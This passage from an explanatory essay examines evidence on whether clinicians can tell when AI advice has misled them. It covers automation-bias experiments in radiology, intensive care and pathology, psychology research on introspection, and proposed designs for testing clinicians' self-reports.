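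Participants made the right decision 62.5% of the time (20 of 32) when the suggestion was correct and 40.0% of the time (4 of 10) when it was wrong. Their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.31 with a correct suggestion and 1.40 with a wrong one.

With only ten decisions under wrong advice, the drop in accuracy and the slightly higher confidence could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that wrong suggestions made participants hesitate. The paper also reports higher confidence with the software (1.33) than without it (1.09). Leroy and colleagues call this difference significant in their discussion, but its p-value is .058, just above the usual threshold of .05. The difference also doesn't show whether participants could tell good suggestions from bad, because it compares having the software with not having it.

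A clinician who spots the software's error and overrules it should be confident, so high confidence under wrong advice is not always a bad sign. Participants who had finished their medical training were right in four of their six decisions under wrong advice, with an average confidence of 1.50. Those still in training were wrong in all four of theirs, yet their confidence averaged 1.25, compared with 0.70 when they had no software. Four decisions are too few to prove anything about trainees, but the result is consistent with their being misled without noticing. The 50 general practitioners who received wrong advice about skin lesions showed a similar pattern, becoming less accurate and more confident.

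The researchers had meant to remove every mention of a diagnosis from the notes, but they accidentally left in a sentence stating that one child had autism. The software suggested that this child did not have autism. Four of the six participants who read these notes with the software made the wrong decision, so they had either missed the sentence or discounted it. Three of the six who read the notes without the software were also wrong, so participants missed or discounted the sentence almost as often without the AI.

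### Intensive-care doctors who stopped unsafe advice

The best evidence that clinicians do notice when the AI is wrong comes from the simulated ward where eye-tracking glasses recorded the gaze of 19 intensive-care doctors. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the decisions of all 38 doctors who took part. Each doctor went through six scenarios, four with a safe AI recommendation and two with an unsafe one. After choosing doses in each scenario, the doctors said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

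The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would have let through about 13 of the 76 unsafe ones. The paper's abstract gives 92% because it also counts doctors who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. A senior colleague would probably have caught the error, but doctors had asked for a second opinion in 40% of scenarios before they saw any recommendation, so some of the extra nine points may reflect ordinary caution rather than suspicion of the AI.

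Once the doctors had decided, they were hard to persuade otherwise. In one unsafe scenario per doctor, an experimenter playing the nurse tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Only two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the unsafe recommendation to accepting it.

These doctors had several advantages over a doctor on a busy ward. They had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the AI on current patients. The unsafe doses were extreme, chosen so that most specialists would reject them. Above all, the researchers asked them whether each recommendation should be stopped. That question makes a doctor consider whether the dose is dangerous, and hospital software doesn't usually ask it. The 83% is evidence of what intensive-care doctors can recognise when asked to look, and the rate in unprompted work is probably lower.

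Recognising bad advice also didn't clearly protect the doctors from its influence. Festor and colleagues found no significant difference in the weight of advice between safe and unsafe recommendations. Suppose a doctor plans a dose of 0.10, sees a recommendation of 0.50, says she would stop it, and then settles on 0.15. She has detected the error but still moved an eighth of the way towards the recommended dose. She would be right to say later that she rejected the AI's advice, but probably wrong to say that it had no effect on her.

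It is unclear how often this happened, because the researchers do not report dose changes separately for doctors who stopped the recommendation. In one scenario where the unsafe advice clearly shifted doses, the shift seemed to disappear among doctors who had not asked for senior help. The advice may have mostly influenced doctors who already felt unsure.

A larger experiment also found that doctors can improve on poor advice. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 critical-care physicians in the United States on complex cases, where its AI system performed badly. Physicians who received simple recommendations chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, compared with the 31.8% they would have achieved by always following the AI. Even if they followed it every time it was right,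 they must have chosen an optimal treatment in at least 36% of the decisions where it was wrong (24.5 of the remaining 68.2 percentage points).

Sivaraman and colleagues report that the physicians also made some decisions without advice, and that 47.1% of these were optimal. The simple recommendations were poor, but they do not seem to have made physicians' decisions worse on average. When physicians received less prescriptive advice, which the researchers had hoped would leave them freer to reason for themselves, 42.9% of their decisions were optimal.

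These physicians didn't follow the AI blindly. But a physician can choose a better treatment than the AI's because she already had it in mind, without concluding that the AI was wrong. She can also follow one bad recommendation and correct another, and she is likely to remember only the one she corrected as an AI error.

### Errors that never come back

The physicians in the experiments by Vinas and colleagues learned each patient's outcome within seconds, but a radiologist who signs off a head scan overnight for another hospital might not hear about the patient again. She would learn that the software misled her into missing a bleed only if someone later found the bleed, traced it back to her report and told her. She would also have to find out what the software displayed that night.

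Radiologists are more likely to hear about false alarms than about misses. If the software marks a bleed that isn't there and the radiologist agrees, other doctors will act on her report, probably look at the scan again, and may well find the mistake. If she and the software both miss a bleed, the patient may go home, and a small bleed can heal without anyone knowing about it. This may be one reason why the teleradiologists complained about false alerts far more often than they admitted to looking less thoroughly.

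Even when a doctor knows what happened to a patient, the outcome may reveal very little about whether the treatment was right. About a fifth of patients with sepsis die, according to figures cited by Festor and colleagues, and many of them received good care. If a patient dies after a badly chosen dose, the doctor has no obvious reason to blame the dose, and if the patient survives, she has no reason to think about it. To tell that the dose was wrong, she would need to compare many similar patients who received different doses, and few doctors see such a comparison for their own decisions.

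*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on an AI that advised clinicians in African primary care. Evaluators who reviewed the records judged that 115 of its responses, or 7.8%, contained potentially harmful recommendations. Clinicians appeared to have adopted the advice fully in 25 of these cases and partly in 42, and did not act on it in the other 48. The records alone don't show whether clinicians in those 48 cases had spotted the danger or had run out of time. They also don't show whether some who followed the advice would have chosen the same treatment anyway. But a clinician who followed the advice because it looked sound, and whose patient then got better, would have had no reason to count it as an error.

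The doctors whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed said that general practice covers a very broad range of problems and that they often have no colleague to ask, which makes them more likely to accept an AI's suggestion without checking it. Some also found fluent, plausible answers persuasive in themselves. The errors they recalled were often invented references, which a doctor can check in a minute. A wrong suggestion about a rare disease may take months to be discovered, and by then the patient may be seeing another doctor.

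We can roughly estimate what a radiologist might learn from her own experience. If the software missed 20 bleeds in a year of her scans, and she performed like the median reader in the Nottingham mammography experiment, she would find about 14 of them working alone and 8 with the software. She would therefore miss 12, six of them because of the software. If she later learned of one miss in four, she would hear about three that year, among thousands of scans that seemed to go well. On average, the software would have caused one or two of those three, and she couldn't tell which.

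## Why testimony and behaviour come apart

When a radiologist says the AI made no difference, but a comparison with unaided readings suggests it did, she may not know what influenced her. She may remember a check she never made, or believe she is harder to sway than she is. She may know she followed the software and prefer not to say so. She may also be right that it made no difference. The evidence for most of these explanations comes from experiments on students, volunteers and pilots, so applying it to clinicians who use AI requires some inference.

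### People may not know what moved them

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they did something, people infer a plausible cause and report that. In one demonstration, passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned its position, and when asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

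Another of their experiments is closer to numerical advice from an AI. Sixty students guessed how the average student would behave in three psychology experiments, and some of them first learned how one supposedly typical participant had behaved. This information affected their guesses strongly in some cases and not at all in others, yet the students reported the same moderate reliance on it every time. If clinicians' reports worked like this, a survey would give the same result whether the software influenced them heavily or not at all.

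People can also report more influence than there was. Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorise pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nobody reported an effect for some prompts, but for one, the number of students who did was about 2.4 times the number probably influenced.

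Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people report an influence correctly when it is easy to notice and a plausible cause of what they did. A box drawn around a suspected bleed meets both conditions, so their theory gives little reason to expect a radiologist who follows a false mark to deny it. The theory gives more reason to expect denial when the software marks nothing, because a missing mark is easy to overlook and "there was no box" doesn't sound like a reason for a diagnosis. If the theory is right, clinicians should admit commission errors more readily than omission errors. A study could test this by asking the same clinicians about both.

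Nisbett and Wilson wrote that their participants were "virtually never accurate", but this is not an error rate for people in general. They disclosed that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. (They added that they were bad at picking them, since their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports.)

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, got people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. Participants spotted the swap at once in 46 of 354 trials (13%), and in at most 26% when later reports were included. Some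 justified their choice by a feature that only the rejected face had. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap found those explanations as confident and detailed as the others.

The effect, which the researchers called choice blindness, also occurs with jam and tea. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports that people detected no more than a third of the swaps in a similar trick. Politeness doesn't seem to explain the effect. Johansson told the British Psychological Society (BPS) that interviews after the face experiment had ruled out the possibility that people noticed but were afraid to say so.

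A radiologist who has adopted an AI's grade might explain it just as fluently, by pointing to things she can now see in the image. Her explanation would then be poor evidence of what changed her mind. But the experiment asked people to choose the prettier of two strangers, which is a matter of taste with nothing at stake, and a radiologist would probably notice sooner if someone swapped her diagnosis. The experiment also tested whether people recognise their own choices, not whether they recognise what influenced them.

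The most direct evidence on AI comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024). In one of its experiments, 120 members of the public watched a cloud of moving dots for a second and estimated what percentage was moving to the right. They worked alone at first, then with three algorithms in turn. One was always right, one overstated the percentage by an average of 25 points, and one made large random errors. Participants' own estimates drifted about two points in the direction of its bias when they worked with the biased algorithm. Their average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5 when they worked with the accurate one.

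At the end, participants answered the question "To what extent were your responses influenced by the responses of algorithm A?" on a scale from 1 to 7, then answered the same question about the other two algorithms. They rated the accurate algorithm's influence about one point higher than the biased one's. Glickman and Sharot found no difference in the measured influence of these two algorithms, and concluded that people underestimated the biased algorithm's effect.

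That conclusion depends on comparing a gain in accuracy with a gain in bias, which have no natural common unit. The researchers converted both into standardised scores and into percentages of each participant's starting level, but the average starting bias was close to zero, so the percentages for bias are hard to interpret. The participants may also have answered a different question from the one the researchers meant. On every trial they had said how much weight the algorithm should get in a joint answer. If they gave the accurate algorithm more weight, they could reasonably say that it had influenced them more.

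The design also matters for clinicians who say that they look first, because participants always gave their own estimate before the algorithm's answer appeared. The drift must therefore have come from earlier trials. The same thing happened when participants judged whether sets of faces looked more sad or more happy. They called 49.9% of the sets sad before working with a biased AI and 61.4% in the last block of trials with it, even though they still judged each set before seeing the AI's answer.

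A radiologist who has worked beside the same software for a year could truthfully say she reached her opinion before looking at its output, even if the software had changed how she forms opinions. Comparing her logged first and final answers wouldn't reveal this either, because the influence is already in the first answer. Researchers would also need her readings from before the software arrived, or readings by similar radiologists who had never used it.

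Nisbett and Wilson proposed testing whether people have any special knowledge of what influences them by comparing them with observers. Colleagues could read a description of a case and the AI's advice, then guess how much the advice influenced the doctor who handled it. If their guesses matched the log as well as the doctor's own report did, her report would add nothing to what an outsider could work out.

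### What people can report if asked in time

Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied in *Verbal Reports as Data* that people can usually report what they were attending to if asked while it is still in short-term memory. People have to guess when asked about something they never attended to, or for a general account of many past decisions. Ericsson and Simon attribute many of the inaccurate reports in the literature to such questions. They also cite experiments in which reports and behaviour agreed almost perfectly. In one, people who sorted cards by a rule put the card where they said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

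Sorting cards by a rule is among the easiest kinds of thinking to put into words. Reading a scan is much harder to describe, and Ericsson and Simon's own model explains why. They say that immediate recognition leaves few intermediate steps to report, and that people report less about processes they have repeated until they became automatic. Much of an experienced radiologist's work fits that description.

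They also quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who thought that a record of someone's thinking was "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". By this standard, "I saw the box and went back to that spot" is good evidence that the box affected the radiologist, but never mentioning the AI is poor evidence that it had no effect. Even if she explicitly denies being affected, she is reporting an absence, which she can only have inferred.

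Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, set out four requirements for testing whether people are aware of an influence on their decisions. The test should be free of outside pressures, such as the wish to please, and should ask about the information that drove the decision. It should come during the decision or straight after it, and should give people the same cues they had when they decided. Del Gaizo and colleagues asked teleradiologists about thoroughness, but their question meets few of these requirements because it didn't concern any particular scan.

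People describe how they make judgements considerably more accurately under good conditions. Newell and Shanks describe an experiment by Lagnado and colleagues in which participants made predictions from several clues and rated after each prediction how much they had relied on each clue. Their ratings correlated strongly with the reliance that the researchers calculated from their predictions. In another study, Ikomi and Guion used structured interviews to ask 19 flight instructors how they assessed cases. The instructors' descriptions predicted the judgements of 12 of them better than a statistical model of their past judgements did.

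Newell and Shanks also dispute the stockings experiment. People looked at the stockings from left to right, and they may have compared each pair with the one before, preferring the newer pair unless it seemed worse. Because the stockings were identical, they would always have ended up choosing the pair on the right. If so, they chose on quality and were correct to deny that they had chosen by position. Newell and Shanks compare them to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one, since nobody would say that Thursday had unconsciously influenced her.

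The radiologist who missed the thin bleed called the scan clear because she saw no bleed, and that may be a complete and honest account of her reasoning. But the software's label may have led her to look for a shorter time or to dismiss a faint line. Her department wants to know whether she would have found the bleed without the label, and she can't answer that by reporting her reasons, however accurately.

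Psychologists still disagree about how common unconscious influences are. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that the evidence for them is only as good as the measure of what people can report, but they think Newell and Shanks understate that evidence. Researchers can test whether clinicians are unaware of an AI's influence by changing when and how they ask about it. If asking after each case, with the scan still on the screen, makes clinicians' reports match their logged decisions, then much of the mismatch comes from asking too late or too vaguely. If the mismatch remains, it is more likely that clinicians lack access to what influenced them.

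### Checks that people remember but did not make

People can remember evidence that was never there. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, airline pilots who described their decisions after simulated flights were likely to "remember" signs they would have expected to see but that had not appeared. A real engine fire, for example, would normally show up on other instruments besides the warning. A pilot who wrongly remembers those other signs will believe he checked the warning and found it confirmed.

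The pilot is wrong about what the instruments showed, and a recording of the simulator can prove it. The people who chose the stockings could describe everything in front of them and were at most wrong about how it affected their choice. False memories like the pilot's would also make a denial more convincing because they add details, as in "I followed it because the other readings agreed" rather than "I just followed it".

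The error may instead arise in perception. A pilot who expects a second sign may think he sees it, and later remember that mistaken impression quite accurately. To distinguish misperceptions from false memories, researchers could ask some people straight after the decision and others a week later. Misperceptions should already appear in the immediate answers, while false memories should become more common with time.

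Radiologists' claims about searching a scan are easier to check, because an eye tracker records where they looked. False memories of searching would explain little in the Nottingham mammography experiment, where readers' eye movements hardly changed with the AI. But readers might also misremember what they found, for example by recalling a feature that made a cancer look harmless when the image contains no such feature. Looking at the image again can reveal this kind of error, which an eye tracker can't detect.

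Some of the pilots' other statements were more informative. The researchers had tried to make some pilots feel accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Mosier and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result needs replicating. It agrees with the result from Skitka's simulator, where students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors. In both studies, people's reports of their general attitude corresponded to what they did, even though the pilots were unreliable about the details of particular decisions.

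### Self-image and the professional role

Clinicians have reasons to think well of their own judgement. Patients rely on it, and people usually defend medical AI by saying that a doctor will catch its mistakes. Research on the bias blind spot by Emily Pronin and colleagues found that people generally rate themselves as less prone to bias than the average person. Similarly, Steinman and colleagues (2001) found that doctors tended to think gifts from drug companies swayed their colleagues' prescribing but not their own.

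The pattern in interviews about AI looks very similar. Clinicians describe colleagues or juniors who defer to the software, but say that they don't do so themselves. A doctor knows that she intends to be careful but sees mainly her colleagues' decisions, so she can judge herself by her intentions and them by their results without meaning to flatter herself.

Drug-company gifts are only partly comparable to AI advice, though. A gift offers no information about the patient, so a doctor who admits that it influenced her is admitting something improper. An AI's suggestion is supposed to influence her, which may be why most of the ophthalmologists in the study by Kashiwagi and colleagues were willing to say that the AI had influenced them, at least when nobody asked whether it had misled them.

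In some studies of prescribing, general practitioners decide on treatment for hypothetical patients. Researchers calculate from the decisions how much each fact about the patients counted, then compare this with how much the doctors say it counted. Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, found that doctors tended to overrate how much certain facts had counted. She rejected the explanation that they knew how they decided but could not put it into words, and also the possibility that the statistical method had created the mismatch.

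The two explanations that remained were that the doctors' statements partly reflected an ideal of how to decide, and partly reflected the information they had looked at. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), which recorded the information that 30 GPs chose to see, also supports the second explanation. The GPs' ratings of how much each piece of information had influenced them resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, but not of what had affected their decisions.

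If this carries over to AI, a doctor who says "I hardly looked at it" may be right about that but wrong to conclude that it hardly affected her, since reading the word "negative" takes a fraction of a second. A doctor who studied a heatmap for a minute may overstate how much it influenced her. The intensive-care doctors' ratings of the AI's explanations did not correlate with their gaze, but this is a weak counterexample, if it is one at all, because they were rating usefulness, not influence.

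The same GP research contains the best evidence that doctors have some insight into their own decisions. Thirty-two GPs had made prescribing decisions for 130 hypothetical patients, each described by 13 facts. Ten months later, each GP saw 12 bar charts, one showing how much each fact had counted in their own decisions and 11 showing the same for colleagues. Each GP picked the three charts they thought were closest to their own, and 48% of the GPs included the right one, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Newell and Shanks treat this as real self-knowledge.

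The result would arise if about 31% of the GPs recognised their chart for certain and the rest guessed (0.31 + 0.69 × 0.25 ≈ 0.48). The GPs did hardly better, at 50%, with charts of the ratings they had given ten months earlier, so poor memory or the difficulty of telling similar charts apart could explain many of the failures. The test is easier than an interview, because the GPs only had to recognise a description of how they decide.

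A doctor who describes an ideal may just be saying how medical school taught her such decisions should be made. The evidence does not establish that vanity is the cause, since someone who overrates the importance of a patient's age gains no credit for it.

An experiment could separate self-image from both poor access and poor memory by taking away the need to remember. Researchers would show clinicians a set of logs, each listing a first answer, the AI's advice and a final answer, and ask how far the AI had influenced each decision. Some of the logs would be the clinician's own. Half the clinicians would know which ones, and the other half would take them for a colleague's. If clinicians saw less influence in their own logs only when they knew whose they were, neither forgetting nor lack of access could explain it, because both groups would have the same evidence in front of them. (Clinicians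 who know that a log is theirs might also remember a good reason for the change, so the researchers would need to ask for reasons as well.)

### Knowing and not saying

Some clinicians may know that they followed the AI and choose not to mention it. Admitting that the software misled them can be embarrassing in front of a colleague and legally risky in a written record. Others may follow the AI on purpose and not consider themselves misled.

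Deliberately deferring to software can be sensible. Suppose a radiologist answers a yes-or-no question correctly on 85% of scans, the software does so on 94%, and their errors are unrelated. On 1,000 scans they will disagree about 192 times, and the software will be right in 141 of these cases and the radiologist in 51.

If she gives way to the AI every time, she gains 141 right answers and loses 51. The log will contain 51 switches from correct to incorrect, and each will look like a case of being misled. She could reply that nothing misled her, because she followed a policy that got her 90 more scans right overall. This is a fair defence of the policy, but if she had looked again at the scans, she might have kept some of the 51 and still gained most of the 141.

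Fear of blame is a less admirable reason for deferring to AI. Suppose a doctor thinks treatment A is slightly better for a patient, but the software recommends B. If she chooses A and the patient does badly, the record will show that she overrode the software, whereas she could defend B by pointing to the recommendation. She may then pick the treatment she thinks is worse and later describe it as her own clinical judgement. Her decision would move towards the AI's recommendation just as if she had been persuaded, but she would know she had chosen it to avoid blame.

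There is some evidence that clinicians feel this pressure. About a third of the teleradiologists surveyed by Del Gaizo and colleagues felt legally vulnerable when they overrode the AI. A 2026 study of 282 mock jurors also examined the risk of overriding AI, using a case in which the radiologist had rejected an AI that was correct. It can't settle whether jurors would forgive a radiologist who was misled into following an AI that was wrong.

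Clinicians can also have reasons both to understate and to overstate the software's influence. After missing a bleed, a radiologist might hide that influence because it suggests that she didn't check. She might equally exaggerate it, since blaming the software shifts some of the fault to the company that made it or the hospital that bought it. We can't predict how liability will affect her testimony without knowing whether she is more afraid of seeming careless or of taking the blame alone.

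Other findings make concealment less convincing as a general explanation. Very few of the teleradiologists admitted to looking less thoroughly, even though they answered anonymously. Anonymity should have given them less reason to hide a lapse, although they may not have trusted the promise of it. The radiology residents who explained their changes to mammogram grades often cited trust in the AI, so some clinicians will admit to deferring when the question doesn't make it sound like a lapse.

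Varying the consequences of honesty would test this explanation directly. A hospital could randomly assign clinicians to give their account in either a named incident report or a confidential interview with an outside researcher. If clinicians admitted being misled far more often in the interviews, those who filed named reports must have known more than they wrote. Clinicians who don't know what influenced them, or who misremember it, should give much the same account in either setting.

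### When the denial is true

A clinician who made the same mistake as the AI might have made it anyway. For a group, the error rate without AI can show how common this is. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to imagine they were clinicians and classify pictures of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. Participants helped by a systematically biased AI made more errors than those who worked alone, even when they had been warned that the AI could be wrong. So, on average, the AI caused errors that would not otherwise have happened.

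The participants were not doctors, and the task was simple enough for most people to do well without AI. Few of the errors would have happened without it, so few of the participants' denials that it had misled them could have been true. Clinical tasks are often harder, and a denial is more believable when the clinician could easily have made the same error alone.

Error rates from three experiments described earlier show how much variation there is in the share of mistakes that clinicians would have made without the AI. If clinicians make mistakes in 29% of cases when working alone and 61% when the AI gives them wrong advice, then at most 29 of every 61 mistakes with the AI (about 48%) would have happened without it.

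| Experiment | Wrong without AI | Wrong with a wrong AI | Mistakes that would have happened anyway, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein and colleagues: cancers on chest X-rays | 2.7% | 20.7 to 33.0% | 8 to 13% |
| Taib and colleagues: cancers on mammograms | 29% | 61% | about 48% |
| Xu and colleagues: primary care doctors and skin photographs | 88.5% | about the same | nearly all |

These figures are rough, because the first two experiments were very small and the 88.5% covers all the photographs, including those the AI got right, but the differences are large enough to matter. If one of the primary care doctors says she would have got a skin condition wrong without the AI, she is very probably right. A radiologist who says the same about one of the chest X-rays is probably wrong, unless she can point to something that made that cancer unusually hard to see.

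A broad denial is easier to disprove than a narrow one. In Skitka's analysis, 38 of the 39 students followed at least one of the aid's six wrong instructions, so a student who denied ever following one would almost certainly have been mistaken.

A clinician who denies being misled may also be right because the answer key is wrong. Even a small error rate in the key matters, because those errors make up a much larger share of the cases where a good AI appears to fail. Suppose the key is wrong on 20 of 1,000 scans. The AI reads those 20 correctly and makes 40 real mistakes on the other 980. Researchers will count 60 AI errors, but the AI was right in a third of them. A radiologist who changed her answer to agree with the AI on one of those 20 scans would be recorded as misled, and she would be right to deny it.

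The size of the problem depends on how researchers establish the right answer. Pathology results and long follow-up, as in the Nottingham experiment, leave less room for dispute than another reader's opinion. If the answer key rests on experts' readings of the same images, a clinician's objection is worth investigating before counting it as a denial. A new panel could read the disputed scans without knowing what the AI, the clinician or the original experts had said. If the panel often agreed with the clinicians, the researchers would have to correct the key and recount the errors.

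## Using clinicians' testimony to evaluate human-AI teams

Some developers of medical AI ask clinicians whether it misled them. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis*, Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested an NVIDIA model that interprets chest X-rays and writes out its reasoning. Two radiologists each read ten X-rays, first alone, then with a list of the abnormalities the model had found, and finally with its full reasoning and a draft report. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), including "The AI did not bias me toward incorrect conclusions." Their ratings of this statement were high with the list and higher with the full reasoning and draft report.

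Myronenko and colleagues think the reasoning scored higher because it made the model more transparent. It may also have made wrong findings more convincing, and a radiologist convinced by a wrong finding would have given the same high rating.

Myronenko, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same statement in *NV-Reason-CT* to test a model for CT scans. Two radiologists read ten scans without the model, then, after a short distraction, read them again with its reasoning and report. Their 20 ratings averaged 4.95 with a standard deviation of 0.22, so 19 must have been "strongly agree" and one "agree".

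Both studies also measured time. Radiologists took an average of 26 minutes per CT scan without the model and 13 with it, and about 5.5 minutes per abnormal X-ray without it and 2.5 with it. Neither paper reports whether the radiologists' diagnoses were right. Myronenko and colleagues describe the CT ratings as preliminary perceptions and say that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

The radiologists' denials may well have been true. But to rate the statement accurately, they had to know which of their conclusions were incorrect, and neither paper mentions giving them the answers first. The researchers had each radiologist's reading from before and after the model's output, so they could have found any correct-to-incorrect switches by comparing both readings with a reference diagnosis. Nobody would have had to read another scan.

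In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, once with an AI model and once without, in random order. Accuracy was 83.2% without the model and 91.7% with it. The model was wrong in 120 of the 5,264 AI-assisted diagnoses, and in 93 of those (77.5%) the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the model's wrong one.

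The 77.5% looks like blind acceptance, but in 81 of the 93 cases the pathologist had also been wrong without the model. In the other 12, the model's wrong diagnosis replaced a right one. Pathologists can only lose a right answer if they had one, and they had one in at most 39 of the 120 cases: these 12, the 26 in which they were right with the model, and one in which they gave a different wrong answer. So they lost it at least 31% of the time. (Some of the 12 may be ordinary variation, since the readings were four weeks apart.)

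The 12 errors are also only 0.2% of all AI-assisted diagnoses, while 477 diagnoses changed from wrong to right. At the same error rate, the 20 readings in the CT study would contain an average of 0.05 such errors. Radiologists would almost always have given the CT model the highest rating, whether they had perfect insight into its influence or none. The CT model probably makes more mistakes than the pathology model, but ten ordinary cases are still too few to distinguish radiologists who have this insight from those who don't.

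### The question as a diagnostic test

If researchers ask clinicians "Did the AI mislead you?" after every case, they can evaluate the answers as they would a blood test. The condition to detect is an AI-induced error, which here means that a clinician changes a correct decision to an incorrect one within one sitting. Sensitivity is the share of these errors after which clinicians answer "yes". The false-alarm rate is the share of all other cases after which they answer "yes".

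In this invented example, clinicians make 1,000 decisions with AI, and 60 of them are AI-induced errors.

| Answer | AI-induced error | No AI-induced error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, it misled me" | 12 | 19 | 31 |
| "No" | 48 | 921 | 969 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is 12/60, or 20%, and the false-alarm rate is 19/940, or about 2%. The 19 false alarms might come from clinicians who blamed the AI for mistakes already in their first answer.

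Clinicians say "yes" in only 3.1% of cases, about half the true 6% rate of AI-induced errors, and most of those answers are false alarms. A "no" is hardly more informative, since it lowers the probability of an AI-induced error only from 6.0% to 5.0% (48/969).

If researchers know the sensitivity and the false-alarm rate, they can work back from the share of "yes" answers to the share of errors:

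error rate = (share of "yes" − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this is (3.1 − 2.0) / (20 − 2.0), or 6% if the 3.1 isn't rounded first. If the sensitivity were 80%, the same 3.1% would imply an error rate of 1.4%, and if it were 10%, an error rate of 13.5%. A survey that reports only how many clinicians said "yes" is compatible with all three error rates. If sensitivity equals the false-alarm rate, clinicians are as likely to say "yes" when the AI didn't mislead them as when it did, and the formula divides by zero.

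A hospital that tracks "yes" answers over time could also wrongly conclude that training its staff made things worse. Suppose that after training, AI-induced errors fall from 60 to 40 and sensitivity rises from 20% to 70%. Staff then report 28 errors instead of 12. If they still give about 19 false alarms, the number of "yes" answers rises from 31 to 47, even though there are fewer errors.

Clinicians rarely know that the AI has misled them until they learn the correct diagnosis, so it makes more sense to ask them about this afterwards. Before then, evaluators can ask whether the AI changed their answer, which clinicians may know.

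### Designing a test that links answers to decisions

To find the sensitivity, researchers need to know what clinicians said about each decision and whether the AI spoiled it. Suppose a hospital wants to test software that detects bleeds on head scans. It recruits 12 radiologists and collects 150 old scans for which later evidence established the diagnosis. Each radiologist reads 100 scans with the software and 50 without.

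Radiologists using the software enter an answer before they see its output. This makes any change of answer visible, but it also changes how they work. They must first search the whole scan unaided, so the software can't shorten their search, and they may defend an answer because they have already entered it. Answering first gave little clear protection in earlier experiments, but the effect could be larger for missed bleeds. The results would therefore apply to software that shows its output only after the radiologist answers, and might understate the harm from software that shows its findings from the start. The hospital could show the output immediately on half of the scans and compare final accuracy, but it would then have half as many changed answers to study.

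The software is wrong on 30 of the 150 scans, or 20%. The hospital publishes this rate so that nobody mistakes it for the rate in ordinary use, and it tells the radiologists that some outputs are wrong. Each radiologist sees 20 wrong outputs, 240 in total. At the pathology model's error rate of 2.3%, collecting 240 would take more than 10,000 readings instead of 1,200. But radiologists who keep catching mistakes may stop trusting the software and become harder to mislead than they would be at work. They also know that their mistakes won't harm anyone, because the hospital can't plant errors in the care of real patients.

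An evaluation that plants errors in the software's output should draw them from the software's own past mistakes. Errors that researchers invent for easy scans would be easier to catch than real ones, since the pathology model was often wrong on cases that pathologists also got wrong unaided.

The 50 scans read without software are the baseline. If the hospital rotates the scans among the radiologists, each scan gets eight readings with the software and four without, and nobody reads the same scan twice. This avoids the memory problem, but it means comparing different radiologists on the same scan. At five minutes a scan, the whole test takes 150 hours of reading, a third of it for the baseline.

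The log records the first answer, the time the output appeared, the final answer and what the radiologist would do next for the patient. It includes the next step because the breast-imaging residents sometimes changed a patient's management without changing their grade. Logging is relatively easy once the software supports it, but radiologists may take more care when they know their decisions are being recorded. They may also worry that an employer or a lawyer will see the record, so the hospital should decide who can see it before the test begins.

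After each scan, the radiologist reports whether the software's output changed her answer, made her reconsider it or had no effect, much as in the survey by Rainey and colleagues. The question can alter her next decision, because she may examine the output more sceptically if she expects to be asked about it. By the hundredth scan, she may also be choosing "no effect" just to finish sooner. Asking after only a random half of the scans would show whether the question affects accuracy, but the hospital would have fewer answers to compare with the log.

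At the end, an interviewer with no ties to the developer goes through about eight scans with each radiologist and shows her the log. The scans should include some where she switched her answer, some where she resisted a wrong output and some where she followed a right one. She explains each decision, learns the correct diagnosis, and then says whether she would now call herself misled. Showing her the log corrects her memory of what she answered, but it could also prompt her to make up an explanation, as people in the photograph experiment did when they fluently explained choices they had never made. Her interview account should therefore not replace the answer she gave straight after the scan.

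If the radiologists' first answers are right on 80% of the 240 wrong outputs, and they switch on a third of those, the test will produce about 64 correct-to-incorrect switches. If they acknowledge a fifth of these switches, the estimated sensitivity will be 20%, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, or somewhat more because each radiologist contributes several switches. Halving the number of switches would widen the margin to about 14 points.

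This is precise enough to show that a group of radiologists notices few of the switches, but far too imprecise to rank the 12 by how well they notice their own, because each would have only about five. A correlation across 12 people would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant.

### Software developers who misjudged their speed

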